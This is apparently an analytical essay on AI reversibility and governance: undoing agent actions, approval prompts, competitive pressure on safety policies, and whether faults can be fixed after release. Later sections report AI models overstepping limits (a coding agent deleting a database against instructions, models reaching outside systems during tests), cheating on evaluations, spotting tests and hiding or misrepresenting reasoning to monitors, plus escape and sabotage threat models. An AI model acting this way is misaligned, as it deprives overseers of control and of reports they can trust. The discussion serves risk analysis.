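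Whether an action can be undone may also depend on small technical details. Reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved draft from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Drafts in a rich text editor, which has formatting buttons, were lost in all three. A "close tab" tool can therefore be harmless on one website and destructive on another. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that the existence of an undo command is not enough reason to let an agent act alone.

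### Research on undoing agents' work

Until recently, few researchers had studied rollback for agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27, or about 6%, offered any way to roll back decisions based on information that later proved wrong. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after such information had caused damage, or what resources it required.

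Ding and colleagues did not cover all research on agents, but they deliberately searched for work on rollback, so they probably didn't miss much of it. The figure of 27 may make the field look more advanced than it is, because it combines systems that correct an agent's stored facts, systems that reverse a half-finished task, and systems that undo a completed payment or deletion. Ding and colleagues consider the last kind the most important and the rarest.

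Several newer projects address parts of the problem. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's record and its working environment together, which avoids the mismatch that could lead an agent to pay an invoice twice. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lets an agent return to an earlier state with a note about what went wrong, so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. For changes on other companies' servers, Planarian records a compensating action for each step and runs them during a rollback. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the rollback works only if those actions exist and succeed. Planarian therefore can't undo a hotel booking if the hotel refuses to cancel it.

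Before an agent acts, *POLAR* (2026) looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse the proposed action and shows them to whoever must approve it. A reviewer who sees no such steps knows that a mistake may be permanent. But *POLAR* doesn't simulate the complete state that the action would leave behind, so a recovery plan that looks sound may still fail.

Zhai and colleagues measured how much a good rollback rule helps. In their experiment, a user changed the instructions partway through a task, contradicting something the agent had already done. For example, the user changed an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. Their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, returns to the point just before it, compensates for what it can, and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, they compared this method with other responses,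 including the three in this table.

| Response to the change | Quality (1 to 5) | Steps discarded per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Return to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Know the final instructions from the start | 3.79 | 0 |

Returning to the earliest conflict produced results of about the same quality as starting again and wasted far less work. But it closed only about 60% of the gap between ignoring the change and knowing the final instructions from the start. The tools were also simulated, so no real hotel or airline could refuse a cancellation.

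### Saving copies and asking first

The obvious precaution is for the agent to save the earlier state before every change and to ask a person before any step that a saved copy couldn't reverse. Saving a copy takes little time or storage for a text file but much more for a large database. The copies also have to be kept where the agent can't delete them, and the weakness Crane saw in PocketOS's backups was that they weren't. Keeping copies can also conflict with privacy, since a customer who asks a company to erase their data doesn't want it kept in a folder of old versions.

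Waiting for a person's approval slows an agent down. If an agent working overnight reaches an irreversible step at one in the morning and its user wakes at eight, it loses seven hours. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recordings of 1,209 ordinary tasks to count how often different rules would have required approval. The rule built into their software would have required it 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per task. A rule limited to the most serious actions would have required it 1,087 times. But on a separate set of 29 harmful actions by agents under attack, the built-in rule would have required approval for all 29, and the limited rule for only about 9.

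Agents would ask far fewer questions if software could reliably identify irreversible actions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined 998,481 actions by agents running on its models and judged only 0.8% irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would ask about four of them. Claude judged each action without seeing what came before or after. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, and the share could be much higher for an agent that handles payments or customer complaints.

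Frequent permission requests also make people less attentive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

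Anthropic published these results while replacing the requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasize how poorly people did. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than someone with years of work to lose. Even so, a safeguard that misses more than four in five dangerous commands is weak protection against permanent loss.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the same agent proposed, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single step. An agent could therefore mark the irreversible steps in its plan so that its user can consider them together. This wouldn't have saved PocketOS, because the agent improvised the deletion during a routine task. By Crane's account, it also ignored instructions not to run destructive operations. He argues that tools and access tokens need to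 enforce such rules so that an agent can't disregard them.

Railway has since done this for deletions. Its programming interface now waits 48 hours before it destroys anything, whichever model sends the command. The agent can carry on working during the delay, and its user doesn't have to do anything unless something goes wrong. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so under the new rule he could have cancelled it that afternoon. The delay works for deletions because people rarely need data to be gone at once. It suits few other actions, since an email or a payment may be useless if it arrives two days late.

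## Can a capability be withdrawn once rivals have matched it?

A company is unlikely to lose many customers by delaying deletions, as Railway now does, but it may lose customers by removing a feature they enjoy if a rival keeps it. One firm's release can therefore lead competitors to add the same feature and leave each firm unwilling to remove it alone. This competitive ratchet can keep a harmful feature on the market even when every firm that sells it could switch it off the same day.

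### Two firms and a risky feature

Suppose two firms run chatbots that could imitate anyone's voice from a short recording. The table shows invented numbers for each firm's profit, after subtracting the expected cost of lawsuits if criminals use the feature for fraud. Firm A's profit is listed first.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 8, 8 | 2, 7 |
| **A releases** | 7, 2 | 5, 5 |

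Both firms do best if both hold back, so neither has a reason to release the feature as long as it trusts the other to do the same. But if B releases it anyway, perhaps because it underestimates the fraud, A will release it too, because it earns 5 by matching B and 2 by holding back. After that, a firm that withdraws the feature alone falls from 5 to 2, so neither withdraws it, although both would earn 8 if they withdrew it together.

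Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If releasing alone were worth 10 instead of 7, it would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm gains by releasing the feature whatever the other does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) applied that term to the leading AI companies, which increasingly agreed that they might need to slow down but felt unable to do so alone. By then, more than 1,200 employees of such companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for pacing AI development.

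In both games, a fine of more than 3 for offering the feature would make a firm withdraw it even if its rival did not. In the stag hunt, the government could then abolish the fine, because neither firm would gain by bringing the feature back. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would have to keep a fine of more than 2 permanently.

Published weights make the ratchet harder to reverse. If B has released a voice model that anyone can download, B can no longer go back to withholding it, so A will always choose between 5 and 2. B could leave the ability out of its next model, as Moonshot tried to do with hacking, but the old one would still work.

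### A race with a finish line

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) model a different kind of competition in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *x* − *s* wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

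When two teams know each other's capability, the leader's lead, Δ, limits how much safety it can choose without being overtaken. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing less than *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team will therefore cut its precautions and overtake whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader can stay ahead only by keeping *s* at or below that level.

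With a lead of 0.2 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, giving an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%. If enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also find that the danger can increase when there are more teams and, more surprisingly, when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

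The model assumes that there is one winner, that each team chooses its precautions once, and that only the winner's precautions matter. Those assumptions may suit a race to superintelligence, but they suit chatbots poorly, since several companies sell them at once, can change them every month, and can each cause harm without being in the lead. The model also ends when one team wins, so it can't show whether anyone would withdraw a product afterward.

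### Did rivals cause the releases?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the middle of March 2023 Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Baidu had all launched or announced chatbots. The timing alone is weak evidence that ChatGPT pushed them to release, because several of these companies had been developing similar models for years. There is more direct evidence for Google and Anthropic. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between the model and the public state of the art was smaller. ChatGPT had presumably helped to shrink that gap and so removed a reason to wait, even though Anthropic's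 stated reason is closer to marginal risk than to fear of losing customers.

The response to DeepSeek's R1 is also partly documented. The Chinese company published the reasoning model's weights on 20 January 2025. A week later, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", which is unusually clear evidence that a competitor influenced its schedule. At the end of the month, when a Reddit user asked about publishing weights, he replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". OpenAI published gpt-oss that August. Altman also said the company had been considering an open model for a long time, so R1 was probably one cause among several. OpenAI postponed the release for more safety tests, so competition did not make it publish as fast as it could.

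For image generation, the evidence that competition loosens restrictions is mostly the order of events. Grok began making pictures of public figures with few restrictions in August 2024, and OpenAI loosened its own rules on such pictures in March 2025. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained that the company was moving from blanket refusals to preventing real-world harm, and that employees of AI labs shouldn't decide what people may create. Competition may have influenced the decision, but she justified it on principle. Google's earlier conduct runs against the idea of a ratchet. It stopped Gemini from generating images of people in February 2024, after the model produced historically inaccurate ones, and kept the feature off for about six months while rivals still offered it.

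### Rules that let standards fall

Some developers' safety policies take rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI would have to first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

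Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. Its conditions make it less permissive than it first appears. But OpenAI tracks a danger under this framework only if, among other things, the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". A serious weakness of the clause is therefore that it lets OpenAI lower its standards for the harms that would be hardest to repair by raising them again. The third condition is also easier to meet for a single release than for a whole series, because small additions to risk can compound.

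The clause may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in August 2026 that the framework, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced this commitment with a less firm one in the third version of the policy, which separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause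 dangerous AI development*.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, attributes its looser commitment to a "collective action problem": if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it loosened the commitment in anticipation of what rivals might do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee points out that earlier versions already warned that the company might revise key commitments if others didn't make similar ones. That makes the change less of a reversal, but it also means the original promise was weaker than many readers thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, worry that other firms will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which would create a ratchet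 in safety policies as well as in products.

Google's reasoning is similar. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated on 17 April, describes AI safety as a global public good and warns that some precautions lose much of their value unless the whole industry adopts them. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. The rationale is that releasing a model probably adds little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already public. The corresponding deployment passage on the danger of models automating AI research doesn't mention rivals' models. The April update also tightened the policy by adding lower thresholds for significant risks that appear before a model reaches Google's critical levels.

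| Company | Date of current text | What a rival's conduct can affect | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 (rewrite under way) | The safeguards it requires | Public acknowledgement; no meaningful rise in overall risk |
| Anthropic | 8 July 2026 | Whether it proceeds when risk across the industry is high | Published analysis; approval by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust if the comparison plays a major role |
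| Google | 17 April 2026 | Whether it accepts the remaining risk of misuse | Its overall assessment of the risk |

Each company judges for itself whether its rivals are careless enough to justify an exception. Anthropic's and OpenAI's checks are better than Google's in this respect because outsiders at least learn that an exception has happened, or more people must approve it.

A rule that depends on what rivals do can also raise standards. In a stag hunt, where cooperating is best for each player only if the others cooperate, "I will hold back if you do" is a sensible policy. Anthropic promises something like this for models that could automate AI research. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, it will delay its own until it can make a case at least as strong. It will also delay if it has a clear lead. If a rival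 adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match that safeguard, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is fragile because one careless firm cancels it. If each of five rivals independently has an 80% chance of showing that its model is safe, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In the other 67% of cases, if Anthropic has no clear lead, it hasn't committed to any delay. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but that leaves the decision to the company when it would have the most to lose by holding back.

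### Norms that moved back

Companies sometimes hold back alone even when this puts them at a disadvantage. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August 2026, while Anthropic maintained that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed its planned safeguards. In September, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its strongest model and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by six weeks, although no incident had prompted the delay.

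These decisions are evidence against a strict prisoner's dilemma, in which neither firm would have waited. But delaying an unreleased model by a few weeks is much easier than permanently removing something customers already use. Even without pressure from a rival, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of the first protests.

Facial recognition is a better precedent for withdrawing a product. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM announced that it had stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. Within three days Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to US police until there was a national law. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely. IBM's withdrawal made it easier for the others to follow. However, specialist companies such as Clearview AI kept selling to the police,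 so the withdrawals reduced the supply but didn't end it.

The two largest US school districts have also announced limits on generative AI. New York City banned student use in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, September 2026). New York had blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and dropped that policy about four months later, so the new ban may not be permanent either. The ban also doesn't stop students from using chatbots at home.

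| Reversal | What made it possible | What people could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition for US police, 2020 | Public protest; a few prominent sellers | Specialist suppliers |
| Character.AI's open-ended chats for minors, 2025 | Lawsuits against an identifiable company | Other companion apps |
| Grok's sexualized images on X, 2026 | Public outrage and investigations in several countries | Grok's own app; open-weight image models |
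| Generative AI in two school districts, 2026 | One authority in each district, which doesn't sell AI | Chatbots at home |

In each of the four reversals, either somebody changed the payoffs or whoever restricted the capability wasn't competing for customers. A lawsuit or an investigation works like the fine in the two-firm example, because it makes keeping the feature more expensive than losing some customers. A school district that bans chatbots gives up some benefits, but it doesn't lose pupils to a rival chatbot company. The number of sellers also matters, because three firms can watch each other more easily than thirty can. None of the reversals eliminated the capability, but each made it harder for some people to reach.

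The most capable models lack several of these advantages. Their developers work in more than one country, so no single regulator can make them all withdraw a feature. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September 2026, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent's argument assumes that China would carry on whatever the United States did. If China would instead pause once assured that the United States would too, the two countries are in a stag hunt, in which each prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, and an agreement that each could verify might be enough for both to pause.

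Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and developers could raise the limit as they became more confident in their safeguards. They argue that common standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. But as 凤凰网 notes, they didn't explain how anyone would enforce the limit. One measure OpenAI suggested, how well a model predicts text, is hard to compare between companies, and its published figures come from private code that outsiders can't check. A company that held back under such a limit would have to trust its rivals' claims that they were doing the same.

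## When does correcting later stop working?

Correcting later works as long as somebody notices a harm and fixes its cause before too much permanent loss builds up. This can get harder as models become more capable. Rival developers would have less need for a shared limit if each could always repair its own models in time.

### A model of detection and repair

A simple model with invented rates illustrates the condition. Suppose a fault causes permanent losses, such as deaths, at random moments but at a steady average rate of λ per day. The developer takes *D* days to notice the fault and *R* days to repair it. The chance of at least one permanent loss before the fix is:

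1 − exp(−λ(*D* + *R*))

If noticing takes three days and repair takes one, roughly as with the flattering GPT-4o update, the chance of a permanent loss before the repair is about 0.4% when λ is 0.001 per day and about 33% when λ is 0.1. By the same formula, a developer that accepts a 1% chance of a permanent loss has about ten days to notice and repair the fault at the lower rate and about 2.4 hours at the higher one.

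Real faults can go unnoticed for much longer than three days. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July 2026. The search missed some transcripts, so the company did not find the fourth case, from January, until August. Faults in misuse safeguards can also go unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of the same name, notes that Anthropic overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months.

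The table applies the formula to windows of these lengths. The rates are still invented, so the percentages do not estimate the danger of Anthropic's faults.

| Time before the fix | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 0.4% | 4% | 33% |
| 7 months | 19% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 11 months | 28% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| No fix for ten years | 97% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

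The last row resembles the case of published weights, which the developer can't repair on other people's computers. Even a low rate eventually leads to a permanent loss, unless people stop using the model or build defences against it.

A more capable model can affect every part of the calculation. It may act faster, as the agent at PocketOS did when it deleted a database in nine seconds, and more people may use it. Both increase λ. A model that can hide a fault increases *D*. The formula counts one death and an epidemic as one loss each, so a developer also has to multiply the expected number of losses, λ(*D* + *R*), by their average severity.

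These changes compound. Suppose λ is 0.001 and the developer again needs four days, so the chance of a permanent loss is 0.4%. The next version has twice as many users, works five times as fast, and has a fault so well hidden that the developer needs 30 days to notice it and one more to repair it. The rate rises to 0.01 and the window to 31 days, which raises the chance of a permanent loss to about 27%. Cutting the repair from a day to an hour would then lower that chance by less than one percentage point.

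Capable models can also help developers find faults sooner. After discovering the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It found no other cases of similar severity. Human reviewers could hardly have read that many transcripts. But when one model checks another for misconduct, the results are only as reliable as the reviewing model's judgement and honesty.

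### Failures that allow no second try

The formula holds only if somebody can still make the repair. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that nobody will be able to if an AI powerful enough to kill everyone has the wrong goals. Its developers won't get to study what went wrong and build a better one, so they must succeed on what he calls the "first critical try".

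Yudkowsky thinks researchers with a textbook from a century in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence within months, so his argument doesn't depend on alignment being impossible. But people normally write such textbooks by making mistakes and surviving them. Developers can't train a dangerous system by letting it try to kill people and then correcting it, so they have to train it under safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. He also expects many problems not to appear in weaker systems. For example, an AI would gain little by trying to escape human control until it was strong enough to have a good chance of succeeding.

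Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, develop the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe thoroughly on Earth, but it meets the real conditions of its mission only after launch, when nobody can reach it to replace a faulty part.

Iterative design means building something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), independent alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this process could break down if capability jumps suddenly or if people don't see a problem. He worries in particular about training models on human ratings, because a model can earn a good rating either by solving a problem or by hiding it. GPT-4o's flattery was a mild example of what can go wrong with such training.

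People may also fail to ask the right question. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator and gets a design that works, but doesn't think to ask whether somebody could easily turn the generator into a bomb. Testing the generator wouldn't reveal the danger, and by the time anyone noticed it, the design might be public.

Wentworth concludes that alignment researchers should mostly work on cases in which iteration fails, because humanity will probably survive the others anyway. This advice doesn't establish how likely iteration is to fail. It also leaves out intermediate cases, where iteration would work if developers monitored their models better or moved more slowly.

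### What smaller failures can teach

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that developers will have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks they can learn a lot from experiments and failures before it. Researchers can build small models that deceive people, test methods for detecting the deception, and see which methods keep working as the models improve. On this view, the comparison to a space probe is misleading if developers can first run many cheaper tests in conditions increasingly like those of the critical try.

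Christiano concedes that early failures don't force anyone to solve the problem. A builder whose bridge falls down has to change the design, but an AI company can suppress a model's bad behaviour without understanding it and go on to build a stronger model. He therefore thinks that having no second try makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder for scientists. He also expects AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition in years, possibly months, rather than decades, and he thinks most people greatly overestimate how long this will take.

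Another reply is that developers can get more tries by assuming that a model may be hostile. If they restrict what it can reach and monitor its actions, they may catch an attempted escape and learn from it. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organization Redwood Research, works on such methods but doubts that one caught attempt would make companies stop using the model. In a 2024 essay, he expects sceptics to explain the attempt away and companies to feel pressure to continue because the model is valuable.

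The OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face incident broke out of their test environment to cheat on an evaluation, according to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026). In a separate exercise by UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Neither incident was a catastrophe, so serious but limited failures did come first, as Christiano expected. Companies also responded. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety.

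It is less clear that the companies had learned enough from earlier failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, its reports on the testing of each model, but had not fixed them by the time of the incidents.

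The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano depends on whether the faults that could make a very powerful AI uncontrollable will appear first in weaker systems, in a recognizable form and early enough for people to find a real fix. Even learning a lot from weaker systems may not be enough. Suppose ten different faults could each cause a disaster, and developers have a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one beforehand. If these chances are independent, the chance of fixing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The odds are much better if most of the faults share a cause, or if other safeguards can contain the ones developers miss.

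Recent tests give some reason to doubt that developers will recognize every fault. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included a November 2026 study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests in *Notes*, its collection of short research updates. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. An alignment test provides weaker evidence about a model that can identify it as a test, and a fault that appears only outside tests could go unnoticed for a long time. The study doesn't show, however, that the models behave worse outside tests.

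### Is release still the right boundary?

The Hugging Face attack and the Claude incidents all happened during testing, which is the safe stage for most products. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) points out that a faulty brake line doesn't endanger the public until the car is on a public road. He argues that advanced AI would be different because a system could get out of its test environment, copy itself or manipulate its developers. This was mostly a prediction in early 2023. The incidents confirm part of it, since models did reach outside systems, though in Anthropic's cases people had given them the internet connection, by mistake or on purpose.

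Employees also use models inside the company before release. An agent that helps with AI research may be able to change the code that trains the next model, which no ordinary customer can do. If it sabotaged that code, the fault could pass into later models, and removing the agent wouldn't fix them. If a closed model copied its own weights to an outside server, it would be as hard to recall as an open one.

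Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause catastrophic harm through the company's own use than through customers' use. It assesses reversible and irreversible threats from internal use separately. If Anthropic already knows about a misalignment, or the misalignment appears only in particular situations, the report considers catastrophic harm of either kind "likely to be mitigated". If a model is misaligned throughout and nobody knows it, mitigation is only "somewhat likely". Anthropic considers that case very unlikely, but the difference shows how much its safeguards depend on detecting misalignment.

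A model is easier to correct in some ways when only its developer uses it. The developer can stop every copy at once and repair a fault quickly, and criminals can't use the model unless they break in. But faults may take longer to detect, because outside researchers and customers can't report what they never see. Releasing the model also adds risks, such as misuse by strangers and the harm a faulty answer can do when millions of people receive it.

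Assessments have begun to cover internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation. It focused on "rogue deployments", in which agents operate without the company's permission. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to summarize for the state any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

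Release is therefore only one of several points at which a mistake becomes harder to correct. Giving an agent access to the internet or to a company's training code can come months earlier, and publishing weights can come later.

### How much risk, and how fast it may change

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that misaligned Anthropic models would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low".

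METR agreed with the new rating in its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove passages, though it removed nothing.

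If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, that reassurance doesn't last long. Its successor may be capable of more, and so may not be safe even if the company's safeguards are just as good. Cotra warns that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk, even for the next few months.

METR published another review in November, on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check this judgement because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative,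 to avoid helping competitors.

The best public evidence of faster progress is OpenAI's record of its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki (2026) published the record on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

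Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when it predicts the next piece of text, and the loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

The acceleration may partly be a delayed catch-up. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had reportedly struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. The company may have solved the problem in early 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, which it couldn't repeat. The commenter doesn't claim to be certain, but this possibility is a good reason not to extend the steeper line far into the future.

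Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect some kinds of progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Before OpenAI published its record, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

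A catch-up would still make it harder to correct faults later. Developers have to make their safeguards work on the next model, whatever made it better. If a year's progress now takes a few months, they have less time to learn from each model's failures, and what they learn may apply less to a much stronger successor.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. The article cites more than two dozen sources, who described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training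 new models.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. The spokesperson also cited Anthropic's recent pretraining delay.

Anonymous accounts can't show what share of employees hold these views, and the worried ones may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the sources have seen models that outsiders can't examine, and a slowdown could cost them money. Their description of hidden reasoning matters most for the patch-later approach, because developers rely on that reasoning to notice faults early.

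### Where developers draw the line

The leading developers' safety frameworks all require some precautions before release, and increasingly before internal use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability, and also during development if the capability is "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. In AI research, one sign of Critical capability is that a model can produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months.

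OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, which meant that safeguards had to be in place well before release. Google uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. It reviews the case for a model's safety before an external launch, and in September 2025 it extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the February 2026 version of the company's policy, describes the policy's basic principles as flexibility and a "strong argument" for safety, and notes that Anthropic can change it at any time. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's objection that the company's separate compliance framework has no binding rules on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended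 the framework as necessary for flexibility. The company does review models before deploying them internally, as its August report describes.

| Developer | When safeguards must precede release | Earlier precautions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At "High" capability | Safeguards during development at "Critical" capability |
| Google | When a model reaches a critical capability level | Review before large internal use of models that could speed up AI research |
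| Anthropic | No single fixed line; depends on the argument for safety | Company review before internal deployment |

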